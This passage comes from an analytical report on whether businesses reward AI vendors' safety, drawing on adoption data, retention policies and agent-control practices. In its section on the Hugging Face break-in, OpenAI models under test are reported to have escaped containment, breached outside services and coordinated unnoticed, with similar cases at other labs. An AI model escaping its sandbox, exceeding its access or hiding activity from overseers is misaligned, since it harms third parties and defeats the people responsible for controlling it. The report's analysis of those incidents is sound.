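| The buyer has to secure the servers and check the files for malware | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Training left hidden flaws or political bias in the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker hijacks an agent that runs on the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many American users choose a US host to keep their data in the United States, according to NPR. Amazon's cloud offers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, and Microsoft's cloud offers DeepSeek's. But a buyer still has to read the host's terms. Data access was one of the unresolved issues in August when Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting its Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises. Platforms such as OpenRouter pass requests on to other companies, so an account with an American platform doesn't guarantee that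 an American company runs the model.

Running open-weight models in-house appeals to banks because no outside company hosts them. One large global bank runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own hardware to reduce its use of expensive models such as Claude. According to Zhao, this also avoids the compliance risk of using a Chinese model on someone else's servers.

Changing where a model is hosted does not fix flaws in the model itself. Kulp (2026) points out in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that developers of open-weight models rarely disclose their training data, and that buyers need to take extra care over where they get the files. How much a flaw matters depends on the task. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that political bias would hardly affect the technical work he was testing Chinese models for. A hijacked agent is more worrying because,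 if it has access to email or the web, it can send data out even when it runs on the company's own premises.

Changing where a model is hosted also does not improve its vendor's safety practices, and outside raters have graded DeepSeek's poorly. Anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 gets the weak safeguards that CAISI found in it, although a host can add its own filters.

### Whether a cheap Chinese model overrides a security concern

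Whether using a Chinese model breaks a company's threshold rule depends on what the rule requires. A company that must keep customer data in the United States can comply by running DeepSeek on a server there, but that would still break a rule against Chinese-developed models based on what their training may have left in them. News reports that a company "switched to DeepSeek" usually omit what its rule was and often omit where the model runs.

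Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, came closest to choosing a model on price alone. It makes AI assistants that manage people's email and calendars, and its bill from Anthropic had grown larger than its payroll. In June 2026 it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. Flo Crivello, its founder, told NPR that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper" and called the move a very simple business decision. Lindy's assistants handle sensitive data, most of which belongs to its customers, who would suffer if it leaked. Whether Lindy lowered its security standards depends on where it runs DeepSeek and what it had promised those customers, which Crivello's explanation doesn't cover.

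Thomson Reuters gave a different reason. In August it announced an in-house model, derived from Qwen, for document-review tasks that had run on Claude. According to Nolan, the company's technology chief, Joel Hron, said that companies don't need ever-larger and more expensive models to get useful results, and that specialising an open model can produce a capable one for less. Thomson Reuters kept control of the model and saved money, so nothing suggests that it gave up data security for a lower price.

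Harvey, the legal AI company that had chosen among closed models task by task, trained its new model on top of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The new model was cheaper, and Harvey reported that it also beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

Lists of companies that have adopted Chinese AI can overstate how much those companies use it. eWeek says Airbnb adopted Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Airbnb told CNBC that its AI runs primarily on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is limited (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*).

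Some buyers choose open-weight models because of data security. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that the businesses most interested in these models are those trying to cut costs at scale and those in heavily regulated industries, such as finance and health care, that need to keep data on their own premises. A hospital that replaces Claude with Qwen on its own servers may be paying less and protecting its data better. If it switched to protect its data, an analyst would be wrong to count the switch as a choice of price over security.

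The large companies in UBS's August research are the best evidence against the second line of the argument. They were under the same pressure to cut costs, and many already used cloud providers that offered models at a fraction of the price, yet most didn't make Chinese models a priority. According to Zhao, large traditional companies cared more than technology firms about security, compliance and control, and this was especially true of government bodies, defence companies and their suppliers. Political caution or doubts about quality may also have played a part. As the worked bill shows, a company that has already routed its easy work to a cheap American model may give up fairly little in savings by refusing a Chinese one, so these refusals don't prove a strong preference for security.

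Hosting offers a cleaner test than any of these cases. Several companies, sometimes including the developer, often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. Because every host runs the same files, a buyer that pays more for an American host isn't paying for a more capable model. After adjusting for differences in speed and reliability, researchers could use the extra amount to estimate directly what the buyer will pay to keep its text away from the developer. They could also use OpenRouter's logs to count the American companies that pay it.

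## What customers did after safety failures, disputes and poor ratings

Models and prices changed almost every month in 2026, so a vendor's sales trend shows little about what customers think of its safety. A sudden safety failure can show more, because buyers learn something bad about the vendor while its models and prices stay the same. If many buyers then leave, safety is the likely reason. Three events that year come close to this: a break-in by OpenAI's agents, a failing safety grade for SpaceXAI and Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department.

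### The before-and-after test

The simplest version compares a vendor's adoption share before and after the news. That misleads if the whole market is growing, so economists subtract the change at a comparison vendor that the news didn't concern. They call the method difference-in-differences:

effect = (vendor after − vendor before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose vendor A falls from 40% of businesses to 39% in the month after a failure, while vendor B rises from 30% to 31%. The formula gives an effect of −2 points. This is correct if growing demand for AI would have raised both vendors by a point without the failure, because A would have reached 41%. But if demand was flat and A's lost customers went to B, the formula counts those customers twice, and the true loss is 1 point.

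The formula also assumes that the two vendors would otherwise have moved in parallel. If B was already gaining on A before the failure, it will probably keep gaining afterwards, and the formula will wrongly count that gain as an effect of the failure. A price cut or new model soon after the event, or bad news about the comparison vendor, would also distort the result.

A customer that has paid for a year-long contract may decide to leave on the day of the news but remain a customer for another eleven months. Measuring the response later allows more contracts to expire, but it also gives every vendor time to release new models, which could affect customers' choices too.

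### OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and didn't notice it for several days. Hugging Face reported the break-in first. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (PYMNTS, 2026) identifies one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which businesses were already paying for.

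More bad news followed for two months. By 28 July OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached. In August its staff said the agents had been working together for months before the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Marcus (2026), a critic of the company, noted in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models.

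This was mainly a lapse in vendor safety practice, since OpenAI had failed to contain and monitor its own models. The lapse harmed outsiders. Ramp's figures, all based on its revised method, show how many American businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic before and after the incident.

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (implied) | 39.6% | 38.5% | −1.1 points |
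| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | 1.5 |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 2.9 |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 3.8 |
| August | 39.5% | 43.5% | 4.0 |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | 3.2 |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 |

The July figure is almost no use for judging how customers reacted to the break-in, because OpenAI's admission came ten days before the end of the month and a business that paid for a subscription on 1 July counts as a customer for all of July. For August, the first full month after the news, Ramp initially put OpenAI at 39.8% and Anthropic at 43.8%. It then lowered both by 0.3 points, so even OpenAI's small drop from July may come only from the revision.

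From June to October, OpenAI gained 1.1 points and Anthropic gained 2.4, so difference-in-differences gives OpenAI a loss of 1.3 points relative to Anthropic. But Anthropic had gained 4.0 points on OpenAI in just the two months before June, so OpenAI lost ground more slowly after the break-in than before it. The break-in presumably didn't attract customers, so other things probably moved these shares more than the incident did.

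### Spending and revenue after the break-in

Spending figures can show when customers cut back without leaving. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (Slash, 2026) found that Anthropic retook the lead in AI spending from OpenAI in July, based on payments made with Slash's business cards. OpenAI's admission may not explain the change, because 20 of the 30 days in the data came before it and Anthropic had put its Fable 5 model back on sale on 1 July.

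A larger drop came in the autumn, when OpenAI's share of spending in Ramp's token-bill data fell from 44.2% in the week ending 25 September, the day of the "dozens" disclosure, to 35.1% four weeks later. Price changes probably explain much of this drop. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% between those two weeks, and Anthropic's fell by 16%. If both vendors had kept their September shares of tokens, those price changes alone would have cut OpenAI's share of spending by about nine points, roughly the whole drop.

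OpenAI's token share also fell, from 40.2% to 37.2%, and some of that drop could be a reaction to the disclosure. But a comparison of two single weeks is weak evidence. Kharazian reports that over the whole of October, token spending grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the quarter from July to September, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that enterprise revenue had doubled in a quarter while consumer revenue rose 20%, and that each now supplied about half of the total, according to Sun (孙) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026). These figures are consistent with the overall increase, since enterprise revenue would have gone from $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5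 billion. Friar also said that growth in products for small and medium-sized businesses had exceeded that of the previous six quarters combined, according to Yang (杨) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the same quarter. It grew by about 47%, after growing by more than 140% in the previous quarter. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so their totals aren't strictly comparable. Still, there is no sign in these figures that large numbers of businesses switched from one to the other.

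*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost to OpenAI in the millions in its headline, but this is the cost of the investigation, not lost sales. To search its logs, OpenAI used 3 million AI chip hours, which outside experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. It may simply have moved that computing from its research budget. Even $15 million is 0.15% of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter. No company seems to have said publicly that it cancelled a contract over the break-in.

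### Why the sales figures barely moved

The figures don't show whether OpenAI's customers cared. They are consistent with indifference, which we would expect if safety had little commercial value, but also with customers caring a good deal.

Some customers may have wanted to leave but been tied to a contract. Suppose 5% of OpenAI's business customers decided to leave on 21 July, and all had annual contracts with renewal dates spread evenly over the year. By the end of October, 28% of a year had passed, so only 1.4% of OpenAI's customers would have left, which is less than 0.6 points of adoption share. September's gain of 1.1 points could easily hide that loss. Contracts delaying departures is a better explanation for large companies than for small ones, though. Ramp found in January that OpenAI was losing about 4% of its business customers every month, so many can leave quickly when they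 want to.

OpenAI's products also became cheaper and better. The company cut prices in August, released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and released GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 September. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol matched Astra on a set of software-engineering tasks at about a fifth of the cost, according to Sun. Adoption was flat until September, when Astra launched. The Straits Times credits the recovery to new models, price cuts and agents, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also points to newer models and enterprise products.

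A buyer that follows a trade-off rule could therefore have thought less of OpenAI after July and still have stayed because of the lower prices. In that case the break-in cost OpenAI money, because without it OpenAI might have kept the same customers at higher prices. Customer counts couldn't reveal such a loss. There is no evidence that OpenAI cut its prices to make up for the break-in, and competition with Anthropic is enough to explain the cuts.

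The break-in's implications for customers are also unclear. It happened during OpenAI's own testing, and the victims were other organisations. An insurer that uses ChatGPT to summarise claims learned nothing from it about how long OpenAI keeps the insurer's text or who can read it. A company that lets OpenAI's agents work inside its systems had more reason to worry, especially because one of the models involved was on sale. But it could give the agents less access and remain a customer, so its response wouldn't appear in customer losses.

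Worried customers also had no obviously safer vendor to switch to. Forlini reports that when Anthropic checked its records after the break-in, it found three unrelated cases in which its models had done the same kind of thing. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*, a briefing for heads of security, discusses Anthropic's incident alongside OpenAI's. If the news lowers a buyer's opinion of both vendors equally, safety gives the buyer no reason to switch, however much it cares about safety. Difference-in-differences would then find no effect either, because the news would have hurt the comparison vendor just as much.

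The strongest of these explanations are the limited harm to customers and the lack of a clean alternative, because either would keep even a safety-minded buyer at OpenAI if no contract bound it. Indifference to external harm is probably also part of the explanation for many buyers. Staying with OpenAI doesn't show that they were indifferent to data security.

### SpaceXAI's failing grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year. For its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers from public evidence and the companies' survey answers. The 37 indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and the company's record of incidents, so the index mostly measures vendor safety practice. xAI, now SpaceXAI, got an F, down from a D in December. The panel found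 no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the results of its dangerous-capability tests to release decisions.

Yet in October SpaceXAI gained more customers than any other developer in Ramp's data. Its adoption share rose 2.2 points to 6.3%, so it had over 50% more customers than in September.

Some of this growth may come from existing customers of Cursor, a code editor. SpaceX agreed to buy its maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion, according to Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?*. Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026) wrote about the combination in *Cursor + SpaceXAI* on 14 August. Cursor brought roughly 50,000 enterprise clients. If Ramp began counting these clients as SpaceXAI's in October, the jump would reflect the acquisition rather than buyers' decisions.

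Kharazian doesn't say whether the 6.3% includes Cursor, but it probably doesn't, at least not in full. Ramp still listed Cursor as a separate vendor in its software directory in September, and its token-bill data still separated Cursor from SpaceXAI in late October. But Ramp identifies AI products by the seller's name and the items on the bill. If Cursor's invoices began to carry SpaceXAI's name in October, its customers could have entered the count without anyone at Ramp deciding to add them. The 2.2-point rise is only about 1,900 businesses in a sample of 85,000, so it wouldn't take many Cursor customers to produce it.

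Real purchases could also explain SpaceXAI's growth. The company had launched Grok Bot, an assistant that works across a company's applications and starts at $120 a month. It appears to be the first joint product of xAI and Cursor, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. Kharazian credits the growth to this agent and SpaceXAI's coding product. The new customers weren't yet giving SpaceXAI much of their work, since its share of token spending was 2.2% in late October, slightly lower than a month earlier.

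The table shows the index's grades alongside Ramp's latest adoption shares. The figure for Google comes from ITHome, and Kharazian thinks it is probably too low because some companies get Google's AI with its office software.

| Developer | Grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade in December 2025 | Adoption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | 44.8% (October) |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | 40.6% (October) |
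| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | 6.2% (July) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | not published |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | not published |
| SpaceXAI | F | 0.65 | D | 6.3% (October) |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | 0.3% (September) |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | 0.2% (September) |

At first sight, the table suggests that customers favour safer developers. Among the six developers with both figures, the rankings by safety score and adoption are the same except that Google and SpaceXAI swap places, and the correlation between score and adoption is about 0.86. If the rankings were unrelated, they would agree this closely only about once in 120 times.

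But six vendors are too few to show what causes the correlation. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the strongest models for most of the year, the best-known products and the money to pay for safety teams and outside tests. Separating the effect of safety from that of capability would require vendors that are strong on one and weak on the other, and Google comes closest. Ramp's customers are American, which puts Mistral and DeepSeek at a disadvantage whatever their grades. The DeepSeek figure also leaves out companies that use its models through another host.

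Changes in grades over time are more informative than their levels, and they suggest the opposite. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's grades both fell, and both companies then gained customers. But that is only two vendors, and a grade gives buyers little new information. OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the break-in, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Buyers who had followed the Grok scandal would have learned little from SpaceXAI's F, and those who hadn't may never have heard of the index.

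SpaceXAI's rise shows that a vendor can grow quickly despite a failing grade for its safety practices. Over 93% of businesses in the sample still don't pay SpaceXAI, and their reasons are unknown, so the grade may have put some of them off. When Forrester asked whether enterprises would trust SpaceX, one of its main doubts was whether the company would stay committed to business software, a question of trust that has little to do with safety.

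### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The third case differs because Anthropic got into trouble for keeping a limit on how its models could be used. The Defense Department had demanded unrestricted use of them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up the contract. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a vendor's business with both the military and its contractors. The formal designation followed in early March, and a federal judge temporarily blocked it later that month. Meanwhile, OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the department.

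| Month | Anthropic | Change | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 points | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | +4.9 | about 35.4% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% |

These figures use Ramp's old method. Ramp concluded from them that businesses had "shrugged it off" and that the government's threat had lost much of its credibility.

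Most of these businesses had little reason to be deterred, though, because the designation mattered chiefly to companies with military work and the court blocked it within weeks. Any defence suppliers that dropped Claude on their lawyers' advice would have been few compared with the thousands of other companies that signed up that month. Anthropic's growth was also speeding up before the dispute, mainly because of its coding products. Its monthly gain had increased by about two points between January and February, and it rose by a little over one more in March. Without the dispute, the March gain might have been somewhat larger or smaller.

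The dispute could also have driven some buyers away and attracted others. Keeping a vendor that the government had called a risk became legally awkward for some companies. Others may have liked that the vendor gave up a government contract over surveillance, or joined the backlash that Kharazian suspected OpenAI's agreement had caused. If the two reactions were about equally strong, adoption would look the same as if nobody had reacted.

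The best evidence for a backlash is in OpenAI's figures. According to Axios, its share hardly changed in March, then fell by 2.9 points in April, a net loss of about one business customer in twelve. No month after the Hugging Face break-in had a loss close to that size. A delay of a few weeks would make sense if companies waited for their monthly subscriptions to run out.

But companies that replaced ChatGPT with Claude because Claude wrote better code would have produced the same drop. Part of the drop may also come from the old method, and nobody can tell how much without a revised figure for March. The Pentagon agreement also wasn't a safety failure in the same sense as a leak, because a company that left OpenAI over it was objecting to how the military might use AI, which is a concern about external harm. If even a quarter of the drop came from such objections, that would be a larger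 reaction to external harm than any other in these data.

### Retention after SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

Older software failures give a better idea of what customers do when a vendor's failure hurts them directly. In December 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds's network-management software. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

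In both cases most customers stayed. SolarWinds had been renewing a little over 90% of its maintenance contracts, and its reports to investors show that the rate fell by only a few points in 2021. CrowdStrike reported a gross retention rate of 97% in January 2025, six months after the outage, down from 98% a year earlier. It also kept growing, by 23% in 2026 according to Tunguz's *A winner in every category*, although growth depends on new customers as well as old ones.

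Gross retention has the same weakness as adoption share, because CrowdStrike's rate falls only when a customer leaves completely. The company's net retention rate, which also includes what the remaining customers add or cut, fell much further over the same year, from 119% to 112%. A rate of 112% means that existing customers were paying $112 for every $100 they had paid a year earlier. Some of the drop came from CrowdStrike giving customers extra products as compensation for the outage, and some might have happened without the outage. Still, most of the commercial damage seems to have been in how much customers bought and what they paid, and a count of customers would have shown almost none of it.

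Airlines care when their computers crash, but they stayed with CrowdStrike because replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and risky, because the company fixed the fault, and perhaps because they expected it to be more careful in future. If customers who suffered directly rarely leave, OpenAI's customers were unlikely to leave in large numbers over harm to someone else, so their staying is weak evidence of how much they care about that harm. The comparison probably overstates how hard it was for OpenAI's customers to leave, because AI models are easier to replace than security software for some uses, such as coding.

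### How large a loss these figures could miss

The vendor in trouble did not visibly lose business customers in any of the three 2026 cases, which rules out a mass departure. If a tenth of OpenAI's business customers had left in August, its adoption share would have dropped by about 4 points. A drop that large would have been obvious, because the largest monthly change under Ramp's revised method between May and October was 1.1 points.

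The adoption figures can't rule out a smaller loss, because estimating one requires a guess about how OpenAI would have done without the break-in. If it would have gained 2.4 points from June to October, as Anthropic did, then it lost 1.3 points, or about 3% of the customers it would have had. If GPT-6 Astra and the price cuts would otherwise have brought it 3 points, it lost 1.9 points, or between 4% and 5%. Neither guess is unreasonable, so OpenAI could have lost roughly one customer in twenty without the figures showing it.

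The published figures could hide a much larger effect for SpaceXAI, which gained 2.2 points in October. If it would have gained 3.3 points with a decent safety record, its F for safety drove away a third of that month's potential new customers.

Adoption share could hide an even larger loss of revenue. Roughly 850 firms supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue in Ramp's sample. If 85 of them stopped paying OpenAI, its adoption share would fall by 0.1 points, which is less than an ordinary monthly revision. Its revenue from the sample would fall by about 8%, assuming its sales are as concentrated as the two vendors' combined sales. Spend share should reflect such a loss, but price changes could obscure it. OpenAI's spend share moved by nine points in four weeks, mostly because of prices.

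Ramp could narrow these ranges with records it already holds. It could track the monthly token use of each business that paid OpenAI in June through the autumn, separating monthly plans from annual ones. If a business on a monthly plan cut its use of OpenAI in the last week of July, before the August price cuts and the September models, that would be much better evidence of a reaction to the break-in than any change in market share. The records would also show whether the businesses that cut back sent the work to Anthropic or stopped giving it to agents.

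## How companies act on safety concerns without changing vendor

Sales figures may not reflect buyers' concern about safety. A company worried by the Hugging Face break-in could keep using OpenAI's model but require a person to approve its agents' actions, cut off the agents' access to customer files, or wait before installing the next release. Ramp's adoption figures would not show any of these precautions, however much they cost.

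### Human approval

The most direct precaution is to require a person to approve an agent's actions before they take effect. This protects against bad model behaviour, including by a hijacked agent, as long as the reviewer recognises the problem. The main cost is staff time. If an agent proposes 1,000 software changes a month and an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends six minutes on each, the review costs $6,000 a month. If it catches two serious errors a month, the company pays $3,000 to avoid each one. This spending does not appear in data on vendors.

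*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports results from VentureBeat's series of company surveys on human approval. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human approval, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August 2026. In August, 32% already allowed this and 24% were working towards it.

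| Survey (2026) | Respondents | Allow some unreviewed changes, or plan to | Expect to keep human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | about two-thirds | not published |
| July | 108 | 75% | 20% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 42% |

The July and August surveys are only loosely comparable. VentureBeat drew a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members for each, so the fall doesn't show that any particular company changed its mind. The groups were also small, with about 118 August respondents working at organisations with autonomous agents. If the proportion was similar in July, a fall of 19 points is more than chance would usually produce between two random samples. But the July figure may have been unusually high, and the fall from June to August was only about ten points, which chance could explain.

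Final decision-makers on AI purchases also made up more of the August group (53%) than the July group (44%). Plumb points out that the share fell among these decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%, but other differences between the groups could still matter. Use of OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, so the August survey probably reached a different mix of companies.

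Companies had reason to become more cautious. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists five disclosures, made between 21 July and early August, about models that had escaped their tests or behaved in unauthorised ways during them. The disclosures involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. In August, 61% of companies that tested agents before release also said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. VentureBeat's data don't show which of these events, if any, changed people's answers.

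Companies have been giving agents more freedom over time. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% said their organisations let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Human approval is still common, though. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, people verified 69% of agents' decisions.

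### Restricted access

A company can also limit which systems and data an agent can reach. One way is an allow-list, a short list of permitted systems, data and actions. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it still works if the agent ignores its instructions. Another way is to divide the work among several narrow agents so that none has access to everything. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI describes this approach in Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026).

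Companies restrict an AI agent's access mainly to protect data, but the restrictions also limit the damage the agent can do if it behaves badly, sometimes including damage to outsiders. For example, an agent that can't reach the open internet can't break into another company's systems. The restrictions also make the agent less useful, since it can't answer a question about a customer's bill without access to customer records.

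The evidence is fairly consistent that companies limit what AI agents can do. Business Standard describes a report by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research on 500 large companies. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. In a survey of 603 business and technology leaders a year earlier, reported by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work.

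But companies may also keep agents on simple tasks because the agents do hard ones badly. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study led by Melissa Pan, surveyed more than 300 teams with agents in use, and its results appear in *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025). Reliability was the teams' biggest problem, and they responded by building simpler agents, 68% of which took fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. This counts as acting on safety in a broad sense, since reliability is part of model behaviour, but a team that wants correct invoices isn't necessarily worried about rogue agents.

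The named examples have the same ambiguity. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that Adobe, Salesforce, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan and the IT services company Kyndryl found that agents pay off when companies use fewer of them for more specific purposes. That limits what agents do, but the motive was a better financial return. Microsoft is a clearer case of caution.

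### Waiting, self-hosting and a second vendor

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a rule that it would keep customers' text for 30 days. The next day, Reuters relayed a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers examined the rule. The delay was over data security, specifically the handling of customer data and confidential information. The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was meanwhile selling Fable 5 to its own customers through GitHub Copilot and its cloud.

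A company that delays adopting a new model goes without its benefits in the meantime. If Fable would save each of 1,000 engineers an hour a week, a ten-week delay would forgo 10,000 hours of savings, worth $600,000 at $60 an hour. A company can also withdraw an AI system after launch. The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers, and 74% said their organisation had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent, according to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The most common reason was exposure of customer data. The figure was 81% among organisations with the most mature governance, perhaps because they notice more failures or run more agents.

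Self-hosting an open-weight model keeps a company's text away from outside companies, but unlike the other measures here, it usually means giving up the strongest model. In *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), Rob Gregory, the security chief at the advisory company Optiv, described self-hosting as trading control for responsibility. A company that self-hosts needs staff who can run and secure the model.

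Figures on self-hosting often come from companies that profit from it. *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026) says that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama, Morgan's company's software for running open models, on some of their desktops. A single engineer trying it out would put a company in that 85%. Morgan says business leaders worry most about where their data goes, but his detailed example is about cost. A financial technology company cut its token costs by 30% after moving most of its engineering work to open models and keeping frontier models for complex problems.

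Keeping a second vendor in reserve lets a company switch quickly if the first one has an outage or a scandal. It does little for data security, and if both vendors handle the company's text, the text can leak from either. Keeping the reserve usable also takes work. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to VentureBeat's October survey said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. A month's work by two engineers at $60 an hour costs about $20,000. Some of the replacements may be upgrades from the same vendor, so the 47% doesn't measure how many companies keep a second vendor in reserve.

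Some companies spread their agents over several suppliers partly because they don't trust any one of them. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median company in another VentureBeat survey ran three orchestration platforms, which are products for coordinating agents. Companies did this largely because they wanted flexibility and doubted vendors' security and permission controls, but they still bought the platforms.

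### The contest over zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a vendor processes a customer's text and keeps no copy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode this promise for companies that already had it in their contracts when Fable 5 came out. Kharazian attributed the retention rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic presented the 30-day rule as its own policy.

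Many customers objected, and an adviser whose company works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that they had an "almost allergic reaction". According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to expose its private questions. A business that turned down Fable 5 could keep using Anthropic's Opus models, so its refusal wouldn't appear in adoption share.

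In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called data retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It also predicted that requiring retention would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

The records matter because a vendor that checks each question separately and then deletes it can't combine the evidence from several questions. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone preparing a cyberattack, and attackers are five times as likely as other users to ask certain questions, such as which security tools can detect remote access. One such question raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker to about 1 in 20,000, which is far too low to justify blocking it. Seven independent questions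 of this kind multiply the odds by about 78,000 (5⁷) and raise the chance to about 44%.

Customers who pushed for data security were working against a part of Anthropic's safety practice that protects outsiders. A law firm that lets Anthropic keep its text for 30 days runs the risk that a hacker steals it, an Anthropic reviewer reads it or a court demands it. Most of the benefit goes to people whom an attacker would otherwise have harmed. The firm gets some of it, because monitoring the text can also reveal that a thief is using its account, but it would rather keep its own privacy while other customers give up theirs.

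OpenAI took advantage of this in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, which promised to keep offering zero retention and noted that some recent frontier models had come without it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Its answer was Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns in text that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores encrypted under the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

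Anthropic changed its data retention policy less than three months after launching Fable 5, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. Warnings will go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee will have to review them. That should work well when a thief is using a bank's account, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but less well when the customer itself is misusing the model.

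It is hard to estimate how much the change reduced public safety. Anthropic (2026) reviewed malicious uses of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, and all the cases it found involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than Fable or Mythos, the two models covered by the retention rule. Retention may have deterred attackers, but Fable also had other safeguards and had been on sale for only a few months.

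The episode supports the argument about commercial value. It is some of the best evidence that buyers' demands on data security can change what a leading vendor does. Customers could read the retention terms, the terms protected their own data, and a rival offered better ones. They still had to trust the companies to some extent, because neither had published an independent audit of its new design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared. Customers also need OpenAI's prior approval for zero retention, and OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers after giving written notice, according to its developer documentation. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse.

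### What the vendor gains

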